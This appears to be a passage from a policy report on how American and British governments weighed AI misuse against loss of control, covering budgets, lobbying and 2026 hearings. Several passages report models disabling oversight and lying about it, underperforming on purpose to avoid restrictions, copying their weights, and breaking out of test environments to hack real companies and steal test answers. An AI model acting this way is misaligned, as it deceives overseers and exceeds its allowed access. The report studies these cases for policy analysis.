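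This evidence reveals little about the threat from China, the potential user of AI that American security documents mention most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may improve states' capabilities proportionally less than amateurs' because states already have experts and laboratories, although even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. A trial with undergraduates is therefore much better evidence for the fear of terrorists than for the race argument.

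### Why loss of control is harder to test

Researchers who study uplift can assume that terrorists exist, but those who study loss of control must show both that a system could escape control and that it would tend to try.

Laboratory evidence on AI systems' abilities was mixed when Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025. The length of tasks that AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but agents still lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from surprises. In one experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Outside such experiments, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to run a copy.

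There was also some evidence that models tended to undermine oversight. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A sceptic can reasonably object that an order to succeed at all costs comes close to inviting such behaviour. But users give forceful instructions too, and a model that switches off its own monitoring because of how a request is worded isn't under reliable control.

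Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result becomes less reassuring as models improve. A bad result isn't conclusive either, because the model may have treated an artificial scenario as a game. Volunteers in an uplift trial usually have no comparable reason to hide what they can do.

Bengio and colleagues were unsure about both dangers. On biological weapons, they noted that one recent model had outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures, but that it remained very uncertain how much this raised the real risk. On loss of control, they concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of any future risk "unusually ambiguous". So a minister who read their review in February 2026 would have learned that misuse was already a danger, though of unknown size, and that loss of control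 might never happen. That was a fair reason to put more effort into misuse in the short term, but not to ignore loss of control, since the reviewers also thought that preparing for it could take a long time. The evidence looked different several months later, after models under test broke into real companies' systems.

### Powers against enemies

Security agencies exist to deal with adversaries. The United States already had export controls when it wanted to keep chips from China, and Britain's renamed institute could call on defence scientists and the Home Office for its work on misuse. Neither country had an agency responsible for dealing with a law-abiding domestic company that might lose control of its product.

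People who want such powers have had to draft them themselves. ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, wrote a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In March 2026 other MPs tabled an amendment to give ministers last-resort powers over data centres and AI models. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* calls this the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk.

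Some campaigners have responded by presenting loss of control as a security matter. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). In Washington, *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres) offers legislators a list of incidents of misaligned behaviour and a policy plan based on "existing national security authorities". It makes sense to use powers designed to counter enemies if those are the powers governments have, and that campaigners do this suggests it matters how well a danger fits existing institutions.

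But institutional fit matters mainly for security agencies. Other parts of government regularly regulate dangerous products without supposing that anyone means harm. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), which gives ControlAI's advice for meetings with politicians, recommends comparing AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe. Lindsey Graham made the same kind of comparison with nuclear power in 2023. Biden's executive order then required American developers to report their safety tests, including tests for evasion of human control, and it needed no new act of Congress. Institutional fit is therefore a good explanation of why security bodies wrote about adversaries, but a poor one of why Congress never created the licensing agency that several senators wanted.

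### Did legislators laugh?

Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He described them under a pseudonym in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue by Orpheus and hath. He didn't know beforehand whether people would tell him that extinction sounded like science fiction. The staff he met were busy, had no settled view, and were grateful to have someone explain what a language model was. Some asked how to deal with faked video, or how to regulate AI without losing to China. Others said they were already worried about machines like Skynet.

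Their interest seldom led to action. Many thought the risk of extinction was real and were glad that someone else was working on it. By Wasil's count, only about four staffers both cared a lot about the subject and were well placed to advance a bill.

Wasil usually didn't emphasise loss of control. He included it in a longer list of threats, and wrote afterwards that he would stress it more if he had the chance again. According to a reply in the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, the list drew on the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, which was attractive because it covered both risks that feel "less speculative", such as malicious use, and those that people had painted as "more speculative", such as rogue AI. Wasil also complained of a culture among AI safety advocates in Washington that discouraged them from saying plainly what they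 believed.

This is the best first-hand evidence that concern for credibility pushed loss of control down the agenda. It shows that advocates censored themselves, but not that legislators rejected the idea. Staff seldom heard the loss-of-control argument at length, so they can hardly have preferred the misuse argument to it.

ControlAI later tried a blunter message in Britain. Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and asked them to sign a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. One in three of the people she met signed, although MPs and their staff had warned the group that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". In a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that the statement had over 100 supporters by February 2026. The first ten were the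 hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to bring in their colleagues.

The main obstacle was unfamiliarity. Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians in the first round knew AI only slightly, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Someone with that impression can easily imagine a fraudster using AI but will struggle to imagine it escaping anyone's control. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. García Martínez found that talk of AI escaping containment could seem abrupt, so she began with the famous scientists and executives who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, then explained why they were concerned.

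Her results suggest that loss of control takes longer to explain than misuse but that politicians will accept it as a risk. However, the results come from her own account of her campaign, and the politicians she describes had agreed to a meeting. Signing a statement also commits a politician to much less than voting for a law. And the statement's warning that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security" leaves unclear whether the danger comes from the systems or from whoever owns them.

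Neither Wasil nor García Martínez tested whether it would have been easier to persuade people about misuse than about loss of control. They could have opened half of their meetings with bioweapons and half with uncontrollable AI, then compared how many people offered to help. Comparing their success rates with each other wouldn't answer the question, because Wasil's meetings took place in Washington just as AI became a major political subject, and García Martínez's took place in Britain up to three years later.

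### Who would bear the cost?

Governments can often put the burden of preventing misuse on someone other than the AI developer. Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales and Chinese companies' access to computing power. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Bengio and colleagues list among the defences against biological weapons, falls to the companies that sell it. Banning hackers does fall to the developer, but it loses only a few unwanted customers by doing so.

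Protection against loss of control is more likely to restrict the product. The damage an uncontrolled system could do depends partly on what it can reach, what it has permission to do and how critical the systems around it are. But people buy an AI agent because it can reach their files and act on its own, so tighter limits usually make it less useful. If a country's rivals don't impose the same limits, its government has another reason to hesitate, because the limits could put the country behind in the AI race.

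Measures against misuse and measures against loss of control don't always differ in how much they burden developers. Guarding a model's weights protects against thieves and against a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Some measures against misuse are also a heavy burden. Users can strip the safeguards out of an open model, for example, so the surest way to keep a dangerous one from criminals is not to publish it. Limits on a model's hacking skills hurt defenders too, because they need the same skills to find and repair flaws.

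Companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, offer a partial check on whether cost mattered. If companies avoid costly promises, we would expect the frameworks to be more specific about misuse than about loss of control, and they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against 65 criteria. The companies tended to concentrate on set categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. On loss of control, they typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take, and the evaluators called these plans "vastly underdeveloped". Most leading developers now test for abilities relevant to loss of control, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the weakness is mainly in their plans for responding to a bad result.

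Besides cost, the gap may reflect what developers know how to do. They can build a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas, but alignment remains an unsolved scientific problem, and no company can promise in detail to use a method that nobody has invented. Their statements about pausing are more revealing, because every developer knows how to stop. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who would decide.

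That reluctance extends to misuse. The median framework earned 18% of the available marks and the best, Anthropic's, earned 34%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several also measure their risk against that of their competitors, which allows them to release a dangerous model as long as a rival's is at least as dangerous. The developer of Beam, for example, compared its model with Kimi K3.

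## Which safety measures received money?

The companies' safety frameworks put more weight on misuse than on loss of control, and government budgets do so only in part. In the United States, the largest new sums went to the officials who try to keep advanced chips out of China. But five months after Britain renamed its AI institute to stress security, the institute launched an international fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

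Some measures target the people who might use AI. Governments enforce export controls, check where chips have ended up, screen orders for synthetic DNA and fight crime that uses AI. Other measures target AI systems through research on alignment, interpretability and oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that may be more capable than they are). A few measures target both, including testing a model's hacking skills, protecting its weights and reporting incidents.

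Companies pay most of the cost of chip location checks, DNA screening, protecting model weights and reporting incidents. A government can care a good deal about these measures and spend almost nothing on them, so its budget is a poor guide to how much it values them.

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology and pursues companies that break the rules. Since October 2022 it has also administered the controls on advanced AI chips. It had about $191 million in the 2025 budget year, which began in October 2024, according to figures in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025).

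In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) budget to $303 million for 2026. Most of the increase, $106 million, would pay for more enforcement agents at home and more export officers abroad. The aim was to stop adversaries from "exploiting U.S. technologies and industrial capabilities", according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) quoted Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, calling the request "the single largest investment in BIS history".

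After an agency requests money, the House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill, and Congress then has to agree on one sum. The House committee proposed giving the bureau everything it had requested. The Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final law, in January 2026, provided $235 million, so the bureau got about two-fifths of the increase it wanted.

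Both the measure and the argument for it were wielder-centric, and the stated reason barely changed from the first request to the final law. The House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary* lists the extra $44 million as a way to combat "the malign activities of foreign adversaries". The Senate Appropriations Committee Majority's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* gives the purpose as keeping sensitive technologies from those adversaries.

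The bureau asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, nearly twice its current budget, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and the number of officials overseas from 25 to 65. The title of his testimony also included the words "the AI Arms Race".

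Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave appropriators the more practical reason that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible, since by Kessler's count the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, well above its whole budget for that year.

The House committee again offered the full amount (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*). On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill, which would give the bureau $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Congress has yet to settle the matter, and the temporary law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science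 Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

These sums are more than the United States spends on keeping AI from its rivals, because the bureau also does a lot of other work. Kessler's list of recent successes included an indictment for diverting servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia, but also a case against Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software. He wanted another $20 million for investigations that can lead to tariffs on goods such as steel and lumber. He did not say how much of the enforcement budget would go to AI chips.

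### Testing models at NIST

NIST houses the American testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 and $56 million in 2026, and has asked for $73 million for 2027. These sums cover standards and measurement research as well as the centre.

Congress allowed up to $10 million of the 2026 money for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST puts the 2026 figure at $11 million and wants to add $16 million in 2027, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the total as $28 million. NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign systems, to find their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. It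 would spend the other $5 million on research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, and four without it.

NIST justifies the increase by promising to speed up innovation and to promote America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It also cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models, but does not mention alignment, interpretability or loss of control. The 34 new positions include five evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive hacking and five AI research scientists. Some of the research scientists might work on alignment, but no job title refers to it. In March, NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for the centre: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition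 with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment has obvious room for research on control.

Testing whether a model can hack may still help people control AI, but someone would also have to study whether the model tends to use that skill against its operators. Staff have little reason to start with that question when their budget is justified by concerns about weapons and China.

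In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued on competitive grounds for funding system-centred work in the same budget. In a letter to House appropriators, ARI (2026) urged full funding of NIST's work on AI, including interpretability, testing and security, and called it critical to "maintaining the United States' edge". In another letter, ARI (2026) supported the increase for the export-control bureau and called chip controls an "indispensable tool of American statecraft", so the group evidently didn't see the two budgets as competing.

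It is not yet clear how much money the centre will get. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The committees' summaries of the 2027 spending bills give only totals for NIST. The House bill would provide $725 million for NIST's research, excluding local projects that members chose. That is $4 million less than the administration requested.

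### American research on the systems themselves

The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research outside medicine, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. Applicants had to propose ways to show that a system which learns from data will stay safe, even in conditions its designers didn't foresee. The programme is system-centred, though it applies to robots and vehicles as much as to a model that might deceive its overseers.

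DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for similar work for years. Its Explainable AI programme (2017 to 2021) funded ways to show users why a model had reached a decision. Assured Autonomy, from about the same time, funded methods for checking that systems that learn stay within safe limits. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception dealt with enemies who alter a model's inputs to fool it, so it serves both purposes. All three have more to do with the military's old worry about unreliable machines than with machines that resist correction. But defence money could evidently support research on AI systems well before loss of control became a political subject.

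Such research now competes for a shrinking budget. The administration proposed cutting the NSF's 2027 budget by nearly 55%, while the House bill would cut it by 20%, to $7.0 billion, according to *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science bodies. The Senate bill would provide $8.8 billion, roughly the NSF's current budget. The White House's senior science adviser said in July that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The $5 billion in that headline is for using AI in science, not for studying whether AI is safe.

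The administration had also tried to cut research the year before. NIST (2025) proposed cutting $125 million from its laboratory programmes for 2026. Congress rejected the cuts (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*). NIST's total funding rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but $663 million of that was for projects that members of Congress had picked. Funding for the laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million, according to Gates and Szakal.

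### Britain's institute and the Alignment Project

Britain set its institute's long-term budget after changing the institute's name. DSIT, the technology department, gave the institute £66 million for the year from April 2025 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. That is a 9% cut followed by a freeze, so inflation will reduce the budget's value further. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million for those four years was part of a £2 billion settlement to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth.

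The department's plan has a single line for the institute, without separating misuse from loss of control. When Kyle announced the criminal misuse team, he described its work with the Home Office but gave no budget, according to the text from UK Parliament. The institute's Challenge Fund, worth £5 million with grants of up to £200,000, also covers both dangers.

The Alignment Project is much easier to classify, because Kyle's reason for it was system-centric. The AI Security Institute opened it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Kyle said that advanced systems already outdid people in some areas, so research had to ensure that the technology "is behaving in our interests" (quoted in Greenberg, *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*). His February statement on the institute's remit had been mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and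 crime, but five months later he was promoting research on a problem that exists even if nobody means any harm.

The fund grew quickly. At an international summit in February 2026, the government announced another £5.6 million from OpenAI and support from Microsoft, helping bring the total to over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project's website gives the same total and number of projects, and describes the money as the awards from its first round. The average is about £450,000 a project, and grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. In the official call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the fund seeks systems that "remain under human control at every step".

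The £27 million includes money from government bodies in Canada and Australia and from several AI companies and philanthropies. The announcements don't give individual amounts, except for OpenAI's pledge. The total is therefore a fair measure of how much the institute and its partners raised for alignment, but the British government contributed only an unspecified part of it.

An older programme, Safeguarded AI, is about twice as large. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research, announced £59 million for it in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The programme's researchers are trying to build AI with mathematical guarantees about how it will behave. They model the part of the world in which a system will act, specify what counts as safe, and look for a proof that the system's actions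 will stay within those limits. If this worked, it would offer some protection even from a system whose goals nobody could inspect.

### Before and after early 2025

In the table below, "undivided" marks an amount that the funder has not split between the two dangers, or between AI and other technologies. Years in the American rows are budget years, except in those for the NSF and Open Philanthropy.

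| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control bureau | 2025 | About $191 million | Licensing and enforcement | Wielders (undivided: includes much besides AI) |
| US export-control bureau | 2026 | $235 million | As above | As above |
| US export-control bureau | 2027 | $450 million requested; $414.2 million in Senate bill | As above; the request would more than double enforcement staff | As above |
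| NIST | 2025 | $51 million | AI standards, measurement and testing | Both (undivided) |
| NIST | 2026 | $56 million, with up to $10 million for the testing centre | As above | Both (undivided) |
| NIST | 2027 | $73 million requested, with $27 million for the testing centre | As above | Both (undivided) |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy | From 2023 | $20 million | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Systems |
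| ARIA | From 2024 | £59 million | Safeguarded AI | Systems |
| British institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | Testing and research, including criminal misuse | Both (undivided) |
| British institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | As above | Both (undivided) |
| Alignment Project, all backers | 2025–26 | Over £27 million | Alignment grants | Systems |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | About $12 million | Technical alignment and oversight | Systems |

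The amounts can't be meaningfully added together because some are annual budgets, others cover several years, and the 2027 figures are only proposals. But the two American agencies have comparable annual budgets, so we can see how one has changed relative to the other.

For each dollar the export-control bureau had in 2025, NIST had 27 cents for AI. That fell to 24 cents in 2026 and would fall to 16 cents in 2027 under the administration's requests. By this measure, the balance has moved steadily towards the bureau, the agency that deals with wielders. NIST's testing centre, however, would gain slightly on the bureau in 2027, because its budget would grow about two and a half times while the bureau's would not quite double. The centre would then have 6 cents for each of the bureau's dollars, up from just under 5. By either measure, the gap in dollars is wide and would grow. The bureau's requested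 increase for 2027 alone, $215 million, is about three times NIST's entire request for AI.

In Britain the institute's own budget fell slightly, while the money available for alignment grew. So far, adopting the word "security" has not displaced alignment research there.

The United States has no matching figure for alignment. The NSF's $20 million was small even in 2023, when an executive order from Biden mentioned AI evading human control. His officials seem to have been much more willing to write about loss of control than to fund research to prevent it. It is therefore hard to argue that the later change of language took much money from such research in the United States, because the research had received so little before.

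### What did the framing cause?

The export-control bureau is the strongest evidence that a framing affected funding. Its managers and appropriators in both parties described the same danger, and the bureau grew while many neighbouring agencies shrank. The administration's 2027 request would cut the Commerce Department's funding by 12.4% overall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The House bill would cut $142 million from the department's International Trade Administration, which also deals with unfair foreign competition, while giving the bureau its full request.

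The China framing does not fully explain the timing, though. Schmidt and Work's commission was already warning about China in 2019, and the chip controls date from 2022, yet the bureau did not get its extra $44 million until 2026. Senators heard about the same threat in 2025 and offered an increase of only $20 million. Something else must have made a difference. It may have been the smuggling cases, Lutnick's promise that the agents would pay for themselves, or an administration that uses trade law for many other purposes.

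The administration also seems to prefer law enforcement to research. In the same 2027 request, the Justice Department would gain 13%, while the science agencies, chiefly NASA and the NSF, would lose 31.3%. The bureau wants hundreds of investigators, which fits that preference whatever they investigate. Its increase would probably have been smaller without the fear of China, but part of the increase may have had little to do with AI.

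At NIST, the framing seems to have affected the purpose of the money more than the amount. AI was the only programme there whose funding the administration proposed to raise in 2027. It proposed cutting quantum science by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, although its own National Security Strategy had listed both with AI as fields in which America should lead. Competition with China was therefore not enough to protect a field's budget, but it helped determine what the testing centre would look for. Biden had told the same office to test whether models might behave maliciously on their own, whereas the 2027 request would pay for tests related to weapons, hacking and Chinese models.

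Earlier commitments explain part of Britain's spending on AI safety. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million in 2023, and ARIA had announced Safeguarded AI before Vance spoke in Paris or Kyle in Munich. Ministers find it easier to keep paying an institute that already has staff and computers than to start one. Earlier commitments don't explain the funding for the Alignment Project, which was new.

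The most likely explanation is that officials who cared about alignment kept funding it under the security label. Kyle had called loss of control catastrophic on the day he announced the new name, so he didn't have to change his mind to support the fund. British officials also justified the same kind of work in several ways. They presented it as a matter of security in Munich and as part of a growth plan in the Spending Review. When OpenAI's money arrived, the government said that alignment would build public trust in technology that was creating jobs. The letter about interpretability and America's edge made the same sort of argument. Much of the system-centred research that received money therefore can't be identified from budget labels alone.

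However, a government that funds interpretability research to beat China will welcome a result that lets its armed forces use AI sooner. It may be less pleased to hear that nobody can yet make a certain kind of system safe, even though people worried about loss of control would most want it to act on that result.

### Who paid when governments did not?

Philanthropists paid for a lot of alignment research outside the companies. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. In February 2025 the foundation invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to give about $40 million. This was twice the size of the NSF programme it had helped to fund, but less than the $44 million that Congress added to the export-control bureau's budget for a single year.

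AI companies are the other main source of money. The Alignment Project lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among its backers. It also lists Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt's commission had described AI mainly as a contest with China, so at least one prominent promoter of the idea that AI's danger depends on who controls it has also paid for research on the systems themselves.

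OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. The company has good reason to want the research to succeed, since customers won't trust a system that disobeys them, but much less reason to pay for a study of whether it should stop building more capable models. A public institute leads the fund with outside advisers, which gives the researchers some independence from the companies whose products they study.

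The companies also employ alignment researchers, and governments rely heavily on what they find. In the blackmail experiment that troubled members of Congress in June 2025, Anthropic was testing its own model. Legislators heard about it because the company chose to run the test and publish the result.

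## Why did loss of control return to the centre of debate in 2026?

In June 2025, members of Congress were troubled by blackmail that took place at a fictional company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into a real company. The alarm in Washington came only in September, after a researcher resigned in protest.

### From the first break-in to the resignation

The OpenAI models escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and data. They were trying to steal the test answers, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report.

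Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta had also disclosed a case. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

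None of these cases was a full loss of control, since nothing disclosed so far suggests that the developers could not stop their models. But they were more than ordinary software faults. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The company's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

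The incidents were also evidence about misuse, because a model that can break into a company without being told to could presumably do it for a criminal too. Platformer reported that safety experts took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. Yet around the same time, Platformer wrote that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied.

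The White House's meeting with the leading companies on 4 August produced a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Trump's June order had already offered the government an early look at some models, so the incidents may have had little influence on the framework. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the company had missed several signs, weeks before the attack, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

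On 8 September, Jacob Coxon left the industry after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, AFP reported in eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). In a post on X, he warned that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity when he left. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that several current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

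In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei asked AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said within hours that they agreed.

### What changed in Congress

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Many of the proposals targeted AI systems themselves, an approach that had been rare in the 2025 hearings.

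Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about uncontrollable AI research in 2025, sponsored a "kill switch" bill. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised legislation that would go much further, pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

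A third proposal followed directly from the break-ins. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted NIST to set standards that would let an organisation identify every AI agent on its network, trace where it came from, watch it and cut off its access. Lawler said the aim was to "make sure that people remain in control". The standards would work equally well against an agent sent by a criminal, so the bill also addresses misuse.

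The older framing persisted. On 14 September, Chuck Schumer, now the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on the testing of frontier AI, Chinese access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The last two subjects concern adversaries, although alarm about American companies losing control of their own models had prompted his request.

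The change is clearest in how some members of Congress talked about China. On 23 September a congressional hearing examined whether the United States and China could make a binding, verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, had asked three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to join American laboratories in slowing down. None replied by his 22 September deadline. He wrote to them again, and IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) quotes his reason: "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology".

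Khanna asked the companies whether they were building systems that could improve themselves, whether they had kill switches, and whether they would admit independent inspectors. He also asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for formal assessments of America's ability to respond if people lost control of an advanced system, and of how well Xi Jinping and the Communist Party understood the danger. In 2025 Mark Beall had told the same committee about a race of "humanity against time", but most of his advice was about beating China. Khanna mainly proposed a treaty with China. He still condemned the companies in the same letters for censorship and for supporting China's armed forces. He also wanted American spies to monitor their laboratories, which could help either to verify a treaty or to win a race.

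### Kokotajlo's testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast the future of AI for OpenAI and now leads a small research group called the AI Futures Project, testified on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Hawley had begun his questions to Amodei in 2023 by asking who controlled the technology, whereas Kokotajlo testified about whether anyone would control it.

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Kokotajlo told the senators that about a thousand AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and that an automated laboratory would have groups hundreds of times larger. People now manage AI systems much as they would manage employees. Automating the research would bring a passive loss of control, in which people would be more like a board of directors, dependent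 on explanations written by the systems they were supposed to oversee.

Kokotajlo thought it would also make active loss of control harder to detect. By his account, the models that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were exceeding their task, even though they had been through alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He expected such tests to become less useful as models learn to recognise them. He also thought that the reasoning models write out before they answer, which researchers have relied on, was becoming less informative. Models that are very good at hacking may also be able to cover their tracks.

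He first asked for more transparency. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development, perhaps to 10% from the half he said OpenAI and Anthropic were using. They could use the rest for safety research or serving customers. He saw the pace of research as a cause of danger, so his proposal is partly structural, but it wouldn't require a company to stop selling AI.

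### Presidents, China and motives

Trump rejected the warnings in a post on 14 September, calling the idea that AI threatened humanity a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That would make safety depend entirely on who is in charge. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House AI task force, thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation rather than to all oversight. Obernolte said that the recent "warning shots" had been very concerning and that Congress should act soon, before a disaster like Chernobyl.

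Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, made a more serious argument. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". An American law would bind only American companies, and the three Chinese companies' silence later in the month suggested that they would not slow down voluntarily. The risk of falling behind depends on what the law requires. The United States could lose its lead under Sanders's pause, but requiring companies to be able to switch off their models should have little effect on it. Winning the race would not have prevented the incidents, since they all involved American models.

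Other Republicans suspected the companies' motives. Troy Downing of Montana said that executives who feared their own products could stop work on them without government help, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina was wary of big businesses that wanted government to suppress their competitors. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports both lawmakers' comments to Fox News Digital.

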